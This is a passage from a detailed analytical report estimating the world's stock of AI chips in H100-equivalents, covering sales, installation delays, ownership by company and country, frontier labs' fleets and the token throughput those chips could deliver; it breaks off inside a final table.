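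If the whole $3.2 billion gap were H100 servers at 2024 prices, it would equal about 80,000 H100e, less than half a percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia would already have recorded the revenue when it sold the chips to their first buyer, so adding them to the world total would count them twice. An estimate by country should move them to China from the country where the buyer claimed to be installing them.

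## From chips sold to chips running: the present total and its growth

Makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI estimates how many were running by assuming a fixed delay between sale and use. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, or about 12 million.

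Three months make such a difference because sales are growing fast. If total sales to date multiply by *g* each year and the delay is *d* years, then:

share running = 1 ÷ gᵈ

The total roughly tripled in 2025, so 76% of the chips sold are running if the delay is three months, and 58% if it is six. If the total had grown only 1.5-fold, these shares would have been 90% and 82%.

### Evidence on the installation delay

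Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD record revenue when they deliver hardware, often to a company that still has to assemble it into servers. The servers then have to be installed in a data centre. The most useful evidence on how long installation takes comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. In May 2025 it put the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it at about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks".

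CoreWeave is only one company, and its figures don't cover the time its hardware spent with a server maker. Epoch AI says that detailed evidence is lacking and assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. From this, it estimates that 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025 (90% interval 55–88%), compared with 74% of Meta's (62–91%). Google's share is lower because more of its chips were new, which doesn't mean that it installs them more slowly. Its stock grew 3.7-fold in 2025, while Meta's grew 2.8-fold.

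A new chip generation can make the delay much longer. Overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI's sales table of January 2026 implies that 9.6 million H100e were running in mid-2025 if the delay was one quarter. Blackwell chips make up 1.8 million of that, so the total would have been 7.8 million if none of them had been working yet. This is an extreme case, since the problem didn't affect every GB200.

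Using one delay for all chips also introduces an error, because some sit idle much longer than others. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest start running almost immediately. If the total triples every year, a uniform one-year delay implies that 33% of chips are running. The true share is 56%, because it includes all the chips that skip storage and a third of those that don't.

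Long industry-wide delays should eventually reduce sales, because customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install. Strong sales are therefore a sign of no severe bottleneck in the recent past. They are weaker evidence about the last few months, since customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply.

The delay may not apply to Amazon's and Huawei's chips, because their counts may already describe chips in use. If they do, adjusting for the delay would subtract the same chips twice.

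### How much makers had sold by late 2026

Published totals for roughly the same date differ. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported more than 15 million H100e. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites 17.1 million from Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*. The January sales table adds up to 18 million, or just over 17 million without the Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI later decided it had overcounted. The table's data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025, and the missing two months account for most of the difference between the table's total and 20 million.

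In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reported that data centres "today" held about 20 million AI chips. That matches the total for the end of 2025, counted in either physical chips or H100e, but both counts had risen by August.

The end of 2025 is the latest date for which the published figures allow a fairly complete breakdown by maker:

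| Maker | Million H100e sold by end of 2025 | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13 | 66% | Epoch AI's estimate ("over 13 million") |
| Google | 3.7 | 19% | Epoch AI's estimate, 90% interval 3.1–4.6 |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | Sales to September, with the fourth quarter assumed equal to the third |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% | 1.4 million Trainium2 and about a million older chips |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% | Other analysts' estimates, combined by Epoch AI |
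| Total | 19.7 | | |

Nvidia and Google account for most of the total, so their uncertainty intervals can be used to estimate a rough interval for all makers. If Epoch AI's quarterly Nvidia estimates were all off by 17% in the same direction, Nvidia's total would be off by about 2.2 million H100e. Combining this with Google's interval, and treating the two errors as independent, gives a total of about 18 to 22 million H100e.

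The total for mid-2026 has to be derived from a growth rate. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the combined 8-bit speed of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The January table gives 12.6 million H100e for mid-2025, or about 12.2 million with the lower Trainium2 count. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 32 million for mid-2026.

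Nvidia had probably sold about 21 million H100e. Blackwell chips accounted for 16 million, half the total across all makers, and older Nvidia chips for about 5 million. Google's total was about 5.7 million, if Broadcom shipped a million H100e of TPUs in the first quarter, as it did in the second. That leaves about 5 million for AMD, Amazon, Huawei and any other makers. This last figure is the least reliable because it is calculated by subtracting the other estimates, so it includes all their errors.

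The total for the end of 2026 can be projected from sales in 2025:

20 million − 6.9 million sold by the end of 2024 ≈ 13 million sold in 2025

13 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million sold in 2026

20 million + 33 million ≈ 53 million H100e sold in all

The 2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast quarterly sales have grown each year since 2024. If sales rose steadily at that rate during 2026, the total would have passed 33 million in mid-2026, close to the 32 million derived above.

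The third quarter also looks roughly on track for this path, which would put sales at about 9 million H100e. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e. Judging by its revenue for August to October, Nvidia sold 1.8 to 2.3 million chips, including Rubin. If each counted as 2.5 H100e, like a GB300, they would add 4.6 to 5.8 million. To reach 9 million, the other makers would need to supply between 1 and 2.5 million, or less if Rubin chips are faster than a GB300.

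Growth in 2026 could be lower or higher than 2.5-fold. The mid-2026 total implies that makers sold about 20 million H100e in the preceding 12 months, 2.2 times the 9 million sold in the 12 months before that. Epoch AI has estimated that new computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Applying these two rates to the low and high ends of the 2025 total gives a plausible range of 44 to 61 million H100e for the end of 2026, though this is not a 90% interval.

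On the central path, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026 if the delay is one quarter, and about 33 million if it is two quarters.

### Why published growth rates differ

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI fitted both trends to the capacity sold each quarter, not to the total stock, although the January caption refers to "total available computing capacity".

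The growth rates differ mainly because they are measured from different start dates. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 came into wide use and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. A trend that starts in 2022 includes that surge as well as the slower growth that followed, so it is steeper than one that starts in 2024.

The next table adds up the January sales data by calendar year, using the 20 million total for 2025 and the projection for 2026.

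| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Growth in yearly sales | Total sold by year-end (million H100e) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 13 | 2.5× | 20 | 2.9× |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 2.5× | 53 | 2.6× |

The total has grown faster than yearly sales in every year. Its growth depends on how large the new sales are compared with everything sold before:

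growth in total = 1 + (sales this year ÷ total at the end of last year)

After the surge of 2023 and 2024, the total kept growing quickly even once sales growth slowed, because the earlier total was unusually small compared with new sales. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the total would eventually grow at the same rate. The data overstates the total's growth in 2023 because it contains no chips from before 2022.

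The data also makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was. It covers only Nvidia and Google until the end of 2023, then adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the trend because it believed the added makers produced less than 10% of the total in early 2024. But in its January table, they account for 25% of the computing power for the first quarter of 2024, although part of this is the Trainium2 overcount. From the fourth quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2024, quarterly sales grew 3.6-fold for all the makers in the table but only 2.9-fold for Nvidia and Google.

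Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence that it has, but the change was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded its first revenue from its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so if the lull was the cause, growth should pick up in the data for late 2026.

The 2.2-fold growth in sales over the year to mid-2026 suggests a slowdown, but it comes from rounded totals and a table that Epoch AI has since revised. Spending trends also imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, while a dollar has bought about 30% more computing power each year. These trends are a loose guide, because spending also grew about 70% in 2025, when sales of computing power grew more than 2.2-fold.

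The total capacity to run AI agents also grew faster than the capacity added by new sales. The total grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier. Epoch AI expects growth in the total to slow, partly because the next improvement in hardware is smaller. In its model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but a VR200, a Rubin chip, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

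### Failed and retired chips

Epoch AI's totals include every chip sold since its data begins, even those that have since broken or been switched off. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figure is controversial. SemiAnalysis describes five-year rental contracts as typical, and Epoch AI assumed a six-year life when it estimated the yearly cost of SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre. Both figures are only indirect evidence of how long the chips will physically last. Lifespans of three and six years make reasonable low and high cases.

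Even the low case makes little difference at present, because the stock is very young. At the end of 2026, chips more than three years old would account for about 1.6 million H100e, or 3% of the projected 53 million. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, only about a year after Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips.

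Early failures wouldn't remove many more chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the average chip is about 13 months old. An illustrative failure rate of 5% a year would then remove about 5% of the total.

Owners may also retire chips that still work. An A100 uses about three times as much electricity per H100e as a GB300, so a company short of power could get more computing from the same site by replacing its A100s with GB300s. But older chips were still in demand in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has mostly Hopper-generation chips.

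Retirement would matter much more if growth slowed. If sales had always grown by the same factor *g* every year, the share of chips older than *L* years would be 1 ÷ gᴸ. For a three-year lifespan, that share is 6% when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 30% when they grow 1.5-fold and 58% when they grow 1.2-fold.

The next table illustrates what would happen if sales reached 33 million H100e in 2026 and then stayed at that level. It is not a forecast.

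| End of year | Total ever sold (million H100e) | In service with a three-year life | In service with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 51 | 53 |
| 2027 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| 2028 | 119 | 99 | 119 |
| 2029 | 152 | 99 | 150 |
| 2031 | 218 | 99 | 198 |

With a three-year life, the stock would stop growing at the end of 2028, because each year's new chips would only replace those sold three years earlier. With a six-year life, it would keep growing until 2031, when it would be twice as large as with a three-year life. Cumulative sales would by then overstate the working stock by 10% with a six-year life and by more than a factor of two with a three-year life. The installation delay would matter less than it does now. A one-quarter delay would leave about 11 million H100e waiting to be installed at the end of 2026, or 21% of all chips sold by then, but only about 8 million, or 4%,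 at the end of 2031.

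## Who uses the chips, and what share could run AI models

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Other companies often use those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their hardware. To estimate how much AI the stock could run, an analyst has to work out who uses the chips and for what, and companies rarely disclose either.

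### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The table combines estimates for the other large owners and uses subtraction to calculate two missing figures.

| Owner | Million H100e at end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | Epoch AI's estimate, 90% interval 4.3–5.9 |
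| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 71% of 20 million, minus Google and Meta |
| Meta | 2.3 | Epoch AI's estimate, 90% interval 1.9–2.8 |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 | Just over 5% of 20 million, excluding smuggled chips |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Epoch AI's estimate, 90% interval 0.81–0.87 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | Chips in operation at its Colossus data centres |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | Remainder |

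Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This will become inaccurate for TPUs as Anthropic starts to buy its own. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide. In 2025 Nvidia said that large cloud companies, not counting Meta, brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI split this among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

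Hyperscalers also pay 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If they make up half the market and pay 10% less, the correction is:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06, or 6% more chips

CoreWeave's figure is better supported, because the company has published its power capacity and, up to 2024, its number of GPUs. Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

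"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, many of them outside the United States. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity. These projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This is the newest split by country, and it comes from a database of chip imports that Epoch AI released in October 2026.

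The database relies on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Customs records show the destination the shipper declared, so they can miss smuggled chips and chips later moved to another country. They also don't show who uses a chip, since cloud companies rent chips to others. ByteDance, for example, is a cloud customer of Oracle.

China's share by ownership is lower, at just over 5%, partly because that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about eight times what the $3.2 billion gap in Malaysian trade records could explain.

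Chinese companies had also legally bought or made 1 to 1.2 million H100e. Adding the smuggled chips gives 1.7 to 1.9 million, or about 9% of the world total, close to the 10% in the import database. But the match would be a coincidence if the database omits most smuggled chips.

An older estimate, for May 2025, put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. Epoch AI based it on its retired list of GPU clusters. According to Epoch AI, that list included less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China, so it undercounted both countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 and warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds.

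### What the five leading labs use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the chips available to five frontier labs in December 2025. The estimates cover chips for research, training and inference, including rented chips.

| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
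| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

OpenAI's figure comes from converting its 1.9 GW into a number of chips. It probably leaves out the hardware Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could raise the figure by as much as 25%.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed a lot about its two Colossus data centres near Memphis. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. Rented chips and smaller sites add roughly 61,000 H100e, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, probably because the estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

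Anthropic hasn't disclosed its capacity, so Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Since a competitor's estimate may be biased, Epoch AI allows a range from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, used about half of this power, and that Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, at about 977, used the rest. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

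Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although its power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which could help explain the gap. Amazon's two Project Rainier sites give a rough minimum for Anthropic's fleet. They held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, probably all for Anthropic, which also rents Nvidia GPUs and TPUs elsewhere.

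The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the least certain, because neither parent company publishes how much of its hardware goes to its lab. For DeepMind, Epoch AI calculates:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 46% is mostly guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity would go to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the half Google keeps for its own use. The average of the two is 46%, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%.

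Other evidence suggests a higher share. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used about 40% of Google's computing capacity. Adding the chips that run Gemini could bring DeepMind to well over half, leaving little for Google's other products and cloud customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also spent about $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent only slightly more on research and development (Alphabet's figure is about 90% of OpenAI's), and Google gets more computing for its money because it uses its own TPUs. The budget line is only a loose indication, since it also covers staff, data and some legal costs.

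The calculation for Meta is similar:

2.31 million H100e owned × 74% running × 52% for the lab ≈ 0.89 million

Chips that Meta rented bring the median to about 1 million. The main competing use of Meta's hardware is its recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. In mid-2025, industry commentators on a podcast guessed that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips that Meta added that year to the lab. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy". Research on frontier models can also overlap with work on recommendation systems, so it is unclear which work to count.

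The five labs' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e in operation if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% of the 12 million in operation if they take two. The 51% is slightly too high, because a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. At the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges, 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would be running, and the five labs would have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million.

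If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the sum of the estimates is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. So the labs probably used between a third and a half of the 16 million.

### What the other chips do

With a one-quarter delay, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs. Nobody has published a full breakdown of what they do, but the figures above give rough sizes for some uses:

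- Meta's recommendation systems and other core products used about 0.8 million H100e, and Google's internal products outside DeepMind about 0.7 million.
- Chinese companies had up to about 1 million, not counting smuggled chips.
- Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.
- Tesla had 120,000 for developing its AI, mainly self-driving software.

These add up to about 3 million, which leaves 7 million. Epoch AI suggests that smaller developers of language models use some of them, as do companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others generate images, video and sound, or run models for biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, whose size is unknown.

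Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses of the hyperscalers' chips: renting them to customers, supplying internal labs and improving the companies' own products. It does not establish which use is largest. Many chips outside the five labs already run language models, so the labs' 38% share of the stock doesn't measure how much of the stock runs such models.

### Training, research and inference

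The best evidence of how a lab divides its computing is OpenAI's spending. The company reportedly spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, including about $8 billion for research and development, which includes training. If a dollar bought as much computing for inference as for research and development, OpenAI had nearly 900,000 H100e for each at the end of the year.

Research and development took more than half of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Epoch AI found that most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Adding up the computation used in the final training runs of OpenAI's released models would therefore greatly underestimate how many chips it needed to develop them.

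The other labs probably used less than half of their chips for inference in 2025. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research and training that year, according to Epoch AI. Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind used about a million H100e, more than 60% of its estimated total, for research and development.

Inference has probably taken a larger share since then, at least at Anthropic. In 2025 the company's revenue was $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of what it spent on cloud computing. By May 2026 its revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion a year. It planned to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or $24 billion at an annual rate, so revenue was nearly twice the cost of computing. Nearly all of this revenue depends on running models for customers. Higher prices or more efficient models could explain some of the change, but probably not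 all of it.

### Three scenarios for running frontier models

The number of chips available to run frontier models depends on how much other work their owners would give up.

| Scenario | Chips included | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of 2026, projected (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present inference use | Half of the five labs' chips | 3 | 8 |
| The labs' whole fleets | All of the five labs' chips | 6 | 16 |
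| Every operational chip | All working AI chips in the world | 12–16 | 33–42 |

To estimate current inference use, the table applies OpenAI's 2025 split to all five labs. If the other four used only 40% of their chips for inference, the 2025 figure would be 2.6 million. Including the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs could raise the table's figure to 3.5 million.

The second scenario requires the labs to stop all training and research. It is technically the easiest expansion, because the labs already control these chips and know how to run their models on them. But a lab that paused this work for more than a few weeks would risk falling behind its competitors.

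The third scenario is an upper limit. It assumes that every owner in every country, including China, gives up all other uses.

The 2026 projections apply the 2025 proportions to the number of chips likely to be running by then. They are probably too low for the first two scenarios, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry and inference has probably taken a larger share of it.

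### What stands in the way of using every chip

Many of the chips outside the labs are already under contract. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, for example, runs until the end of 2031. A lab can still get these chips if it pays enough, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

Chips obtained this way can be expensive. From October 2026, Google is due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. If the GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025.

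*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 blog post, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent. If four-fifths of those were running, that is about 7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using a combined 2.9 million H100e, nearly all rented. If the 9 million includes their chips, the labs could have gained about 4 million more by outbidding every other customer. That would have brought the five labs to very roughly 10 million, well short of the 16 million in the third scenario, because much of the stock is not for rent.

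Meta has little reason to rent out the chips behind its recommendation systems. At 2025 contract prices, renting out those chips, equal to 0.8 million H100e, would have earned $9–12 billion a year. Even at $4.50 an hour, the rent would be about $33 billion a year. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Google's advertising business is similar in size, so it faces much the same choice.

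Older chips can run frontier models, but many have too little memory to do it efficiently. A trillion-parameter model that fits on four B300s would take 13 H100s or 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, with little room left for users' data. The 32 v6e chips count as 30 H100e, three times the total for the four B300s.

OpenAI's chips were also newer than average. Blackwells made up about 60% of its computing power at the end of 2025, compared with about 40% worldwide. Running OpenAI's models on everyone else's chips would therefore add less capacity than expected from the H100e totals.

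Software is another obstacle, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips each need different low-level programs to run a model quickly. Epoch AI lists software stability among the differences that H100e don't capture. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, so a lab with enough engineers can overcome the software obstacle. Without adapting its models to other companies' chips, OpenAI could have used at most the two-thirds of the 2025 stock that Nvidia made.

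Networks would limit inference less than they limit training. Only the chips that hold the same copy of a model need fast links, and separate copies can run in different cities without communicating. A small data centre with a few well-connected racks could therefore serve a frontier model, even if it couldn't take part in a large training run. Older servers with slow links between them would be better suited to smaller models.

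## From FLOP/s to tokens per second

To read or write one token, a language model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each token therefore takes about:

2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

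The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 had a combined 8-bit speed of about 4 × 10²² operations per second, which gives a simple ceiling:

4 × 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 620 billion tokens per second

That is about 75 tokens a second for every person on Earth, which is far too high. In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled this in detail for about 40% of the stock and estimated 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests and only 500 million for long ones. These estimates are lower mostly because they include work that the simple division leaves out, such as reading the input and looking back at earlier tokens, and the time chips spend waiting for data.

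### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token, it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it will use when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in memory as the KV cache. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens.

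In the second stage, decode, the model has to generate the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. With the KV cache, the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step.

Each stage involves arithmetic and moving data between memory and the arithmetic units. Epoch AI assumes that the slower of the two determines how long a stage takes:

time = the larger of arithmetic time and data-movement time

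This simplification is reasonable because a chip can load the next layer's parameters while calculating with the current ones. The sum of the loading and calculation times is also close to their maximum when one is much longer than the other.

The 72 chips in a single GB200 rack can together perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 4 bits and move 576 terabytes of data per second. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 GB when stored at 4 bits each, so the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds (ms) to read them all once. One reading serves thousands of input tokens during prefill, but gives each user only one new token during decode.

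Operators therefore serve users in batches, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for every user in the batch. Even with 100 users, the arithmetic on the parameters would take only about 1% as long as reading them. (With fewer users, the rack can skip reading some of the parameters, because each token activates only part of the model.) Each user has a separate KV cache, however, and the chips must read all of it for every token they generate for that user.

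For a batch of *B* requests, each with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI's formulas give roughly these times on one GB200 rack:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, all 8,000 input tokens | 1.0 ms × *B* | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × *B* |
| Decode, all 1,000 output tokens | 0.5 ms × *B* | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × *B* |

Arithmetic limits prefill and data movement limits decode. With 800 users, prefill takes 800 ms and decode takes 1,268 ms. The rack therefore generates 800,000 tokens in about 2.07 seconds in total, or about 390,000 tokens per second.

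### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

In this example, the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, and the memory connections are mostly idle during prefill. Chunked prefill uses this spare capacity by splitting the next batch's input into pieces and processing them while the current batch decodes. Ideally, the total time is then the longer of the total arithmetic time (1,200 ms for 800 users) and the total data movement time (1,269 ms), and output rises to 630,000 tokens a second, about 60% more than without the overlap.

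Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and output levels off at around 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users then slows down each one without raising total output. The overlap is less complete in practice than in this example, because each user's earlier tokens are stored in a separate cache, and chips can't easily combine the work of reading it with another user's prefill. Epoch AI found that this makes little difference for inputs of 8,000 tokens but matters more for long ones.

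Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chips have to read the large model. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass. Some newer models have extra components that make the guesses, so they don't need a separate draft model. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decoding output for a given batch size. They don't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

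The gain from speculative decoding disappears once arithmetic is the limit, because checking guesses takes arithmetic too. For short requests, it therefore does little to raise the theoretical maximum of 670,000 tokens a second, but it lets a rack get close to that maximum with fewer users, each of whom gets a faster answer.

### Why long contexts cost so much

Attention is the operation that compares each token with earlier ones. Doubling the number of tokens in an input also doubles how many earlier tokens each one is compared with on average, so the arithmetic for attention quadruples, while the arithmetic on the parameters only doubles. At 8,000 tokens, attention accounts for about 0.3 ms of the 1.0 ms that prefill takes per request. At 128,000 tokens, it takes several times as long as the arithmetic on the parameters.

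Long contexts also fill memory and slow down decoding. At 128,000 tokens, one user's KV cache is about 4.5 GB, and the chips read all of it at every step. The cache would be larger without multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values but makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic during decoding. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while the data loads.

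When the model has to process the whole input from scratch, arithmetic grows faster than data movement as the input gets longer. So the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from about 870 users at 8,000 tokens to 130 at 25,000.

### Kimi K2.6 on the world's Blackwell racks

Epoch AI applied these formulas to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which it estimated at 1.9 million and 1.5 million respectively. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6 in 72-chip racks, with 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s. It also required that each user receive at least 35 tokens per second.

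The analysis uses three request sizes. The shortest, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, is common in benchmarks and slightly larger than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The second, with 25,000 input tokens, is typical of coding agents, and the third, with 128,000, represents a longer coding session.

For the shortest requests, the formulas gave 36 billion output tokens a second across all the racks. To see how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. Three adjustments gave the best fit:

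- chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed
- they achieve 30% of their rated memory bandwidth
- each decoding step takes an extra 5 ms, whatever the batch size.

The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also accounts for time spent sending data between chips, which the formulas leave out. These adjustments lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The last column below adds the input tokens that the racks would process in the same time.

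| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 160 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Shared equally, the output would be between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth.

Output falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest requests, but the total number of tokens processed falls by less than a factor of three. Most of the drop in output occurs because the longest requests have 16 times as much input per output token as the shortest. The difference between output and total tokens also matters for comparisons with demand, since companies that announce how many tokens they process usually seem to include the input.

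The adjustments make the estimate more realistic, but they rest on limited evidence. Before calibration, the formulas overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, the most relevant ones here, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack holds. Epoch AI also fitted a single value for each adjustment across all chips and settings. The remaining error could be large, as the Inference Performance Index's twofold error on Kimi K3 suggests.

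### From 620 billion to 20 billion

The table shows the steps from the simple ceiling to the final estimate for short requests. The first four steps follow from the chips' ratings and the size of the requests, and the last two follow from Epoch AI's results.

| Step | Change | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025, at 8 bits | – | 620 billion |
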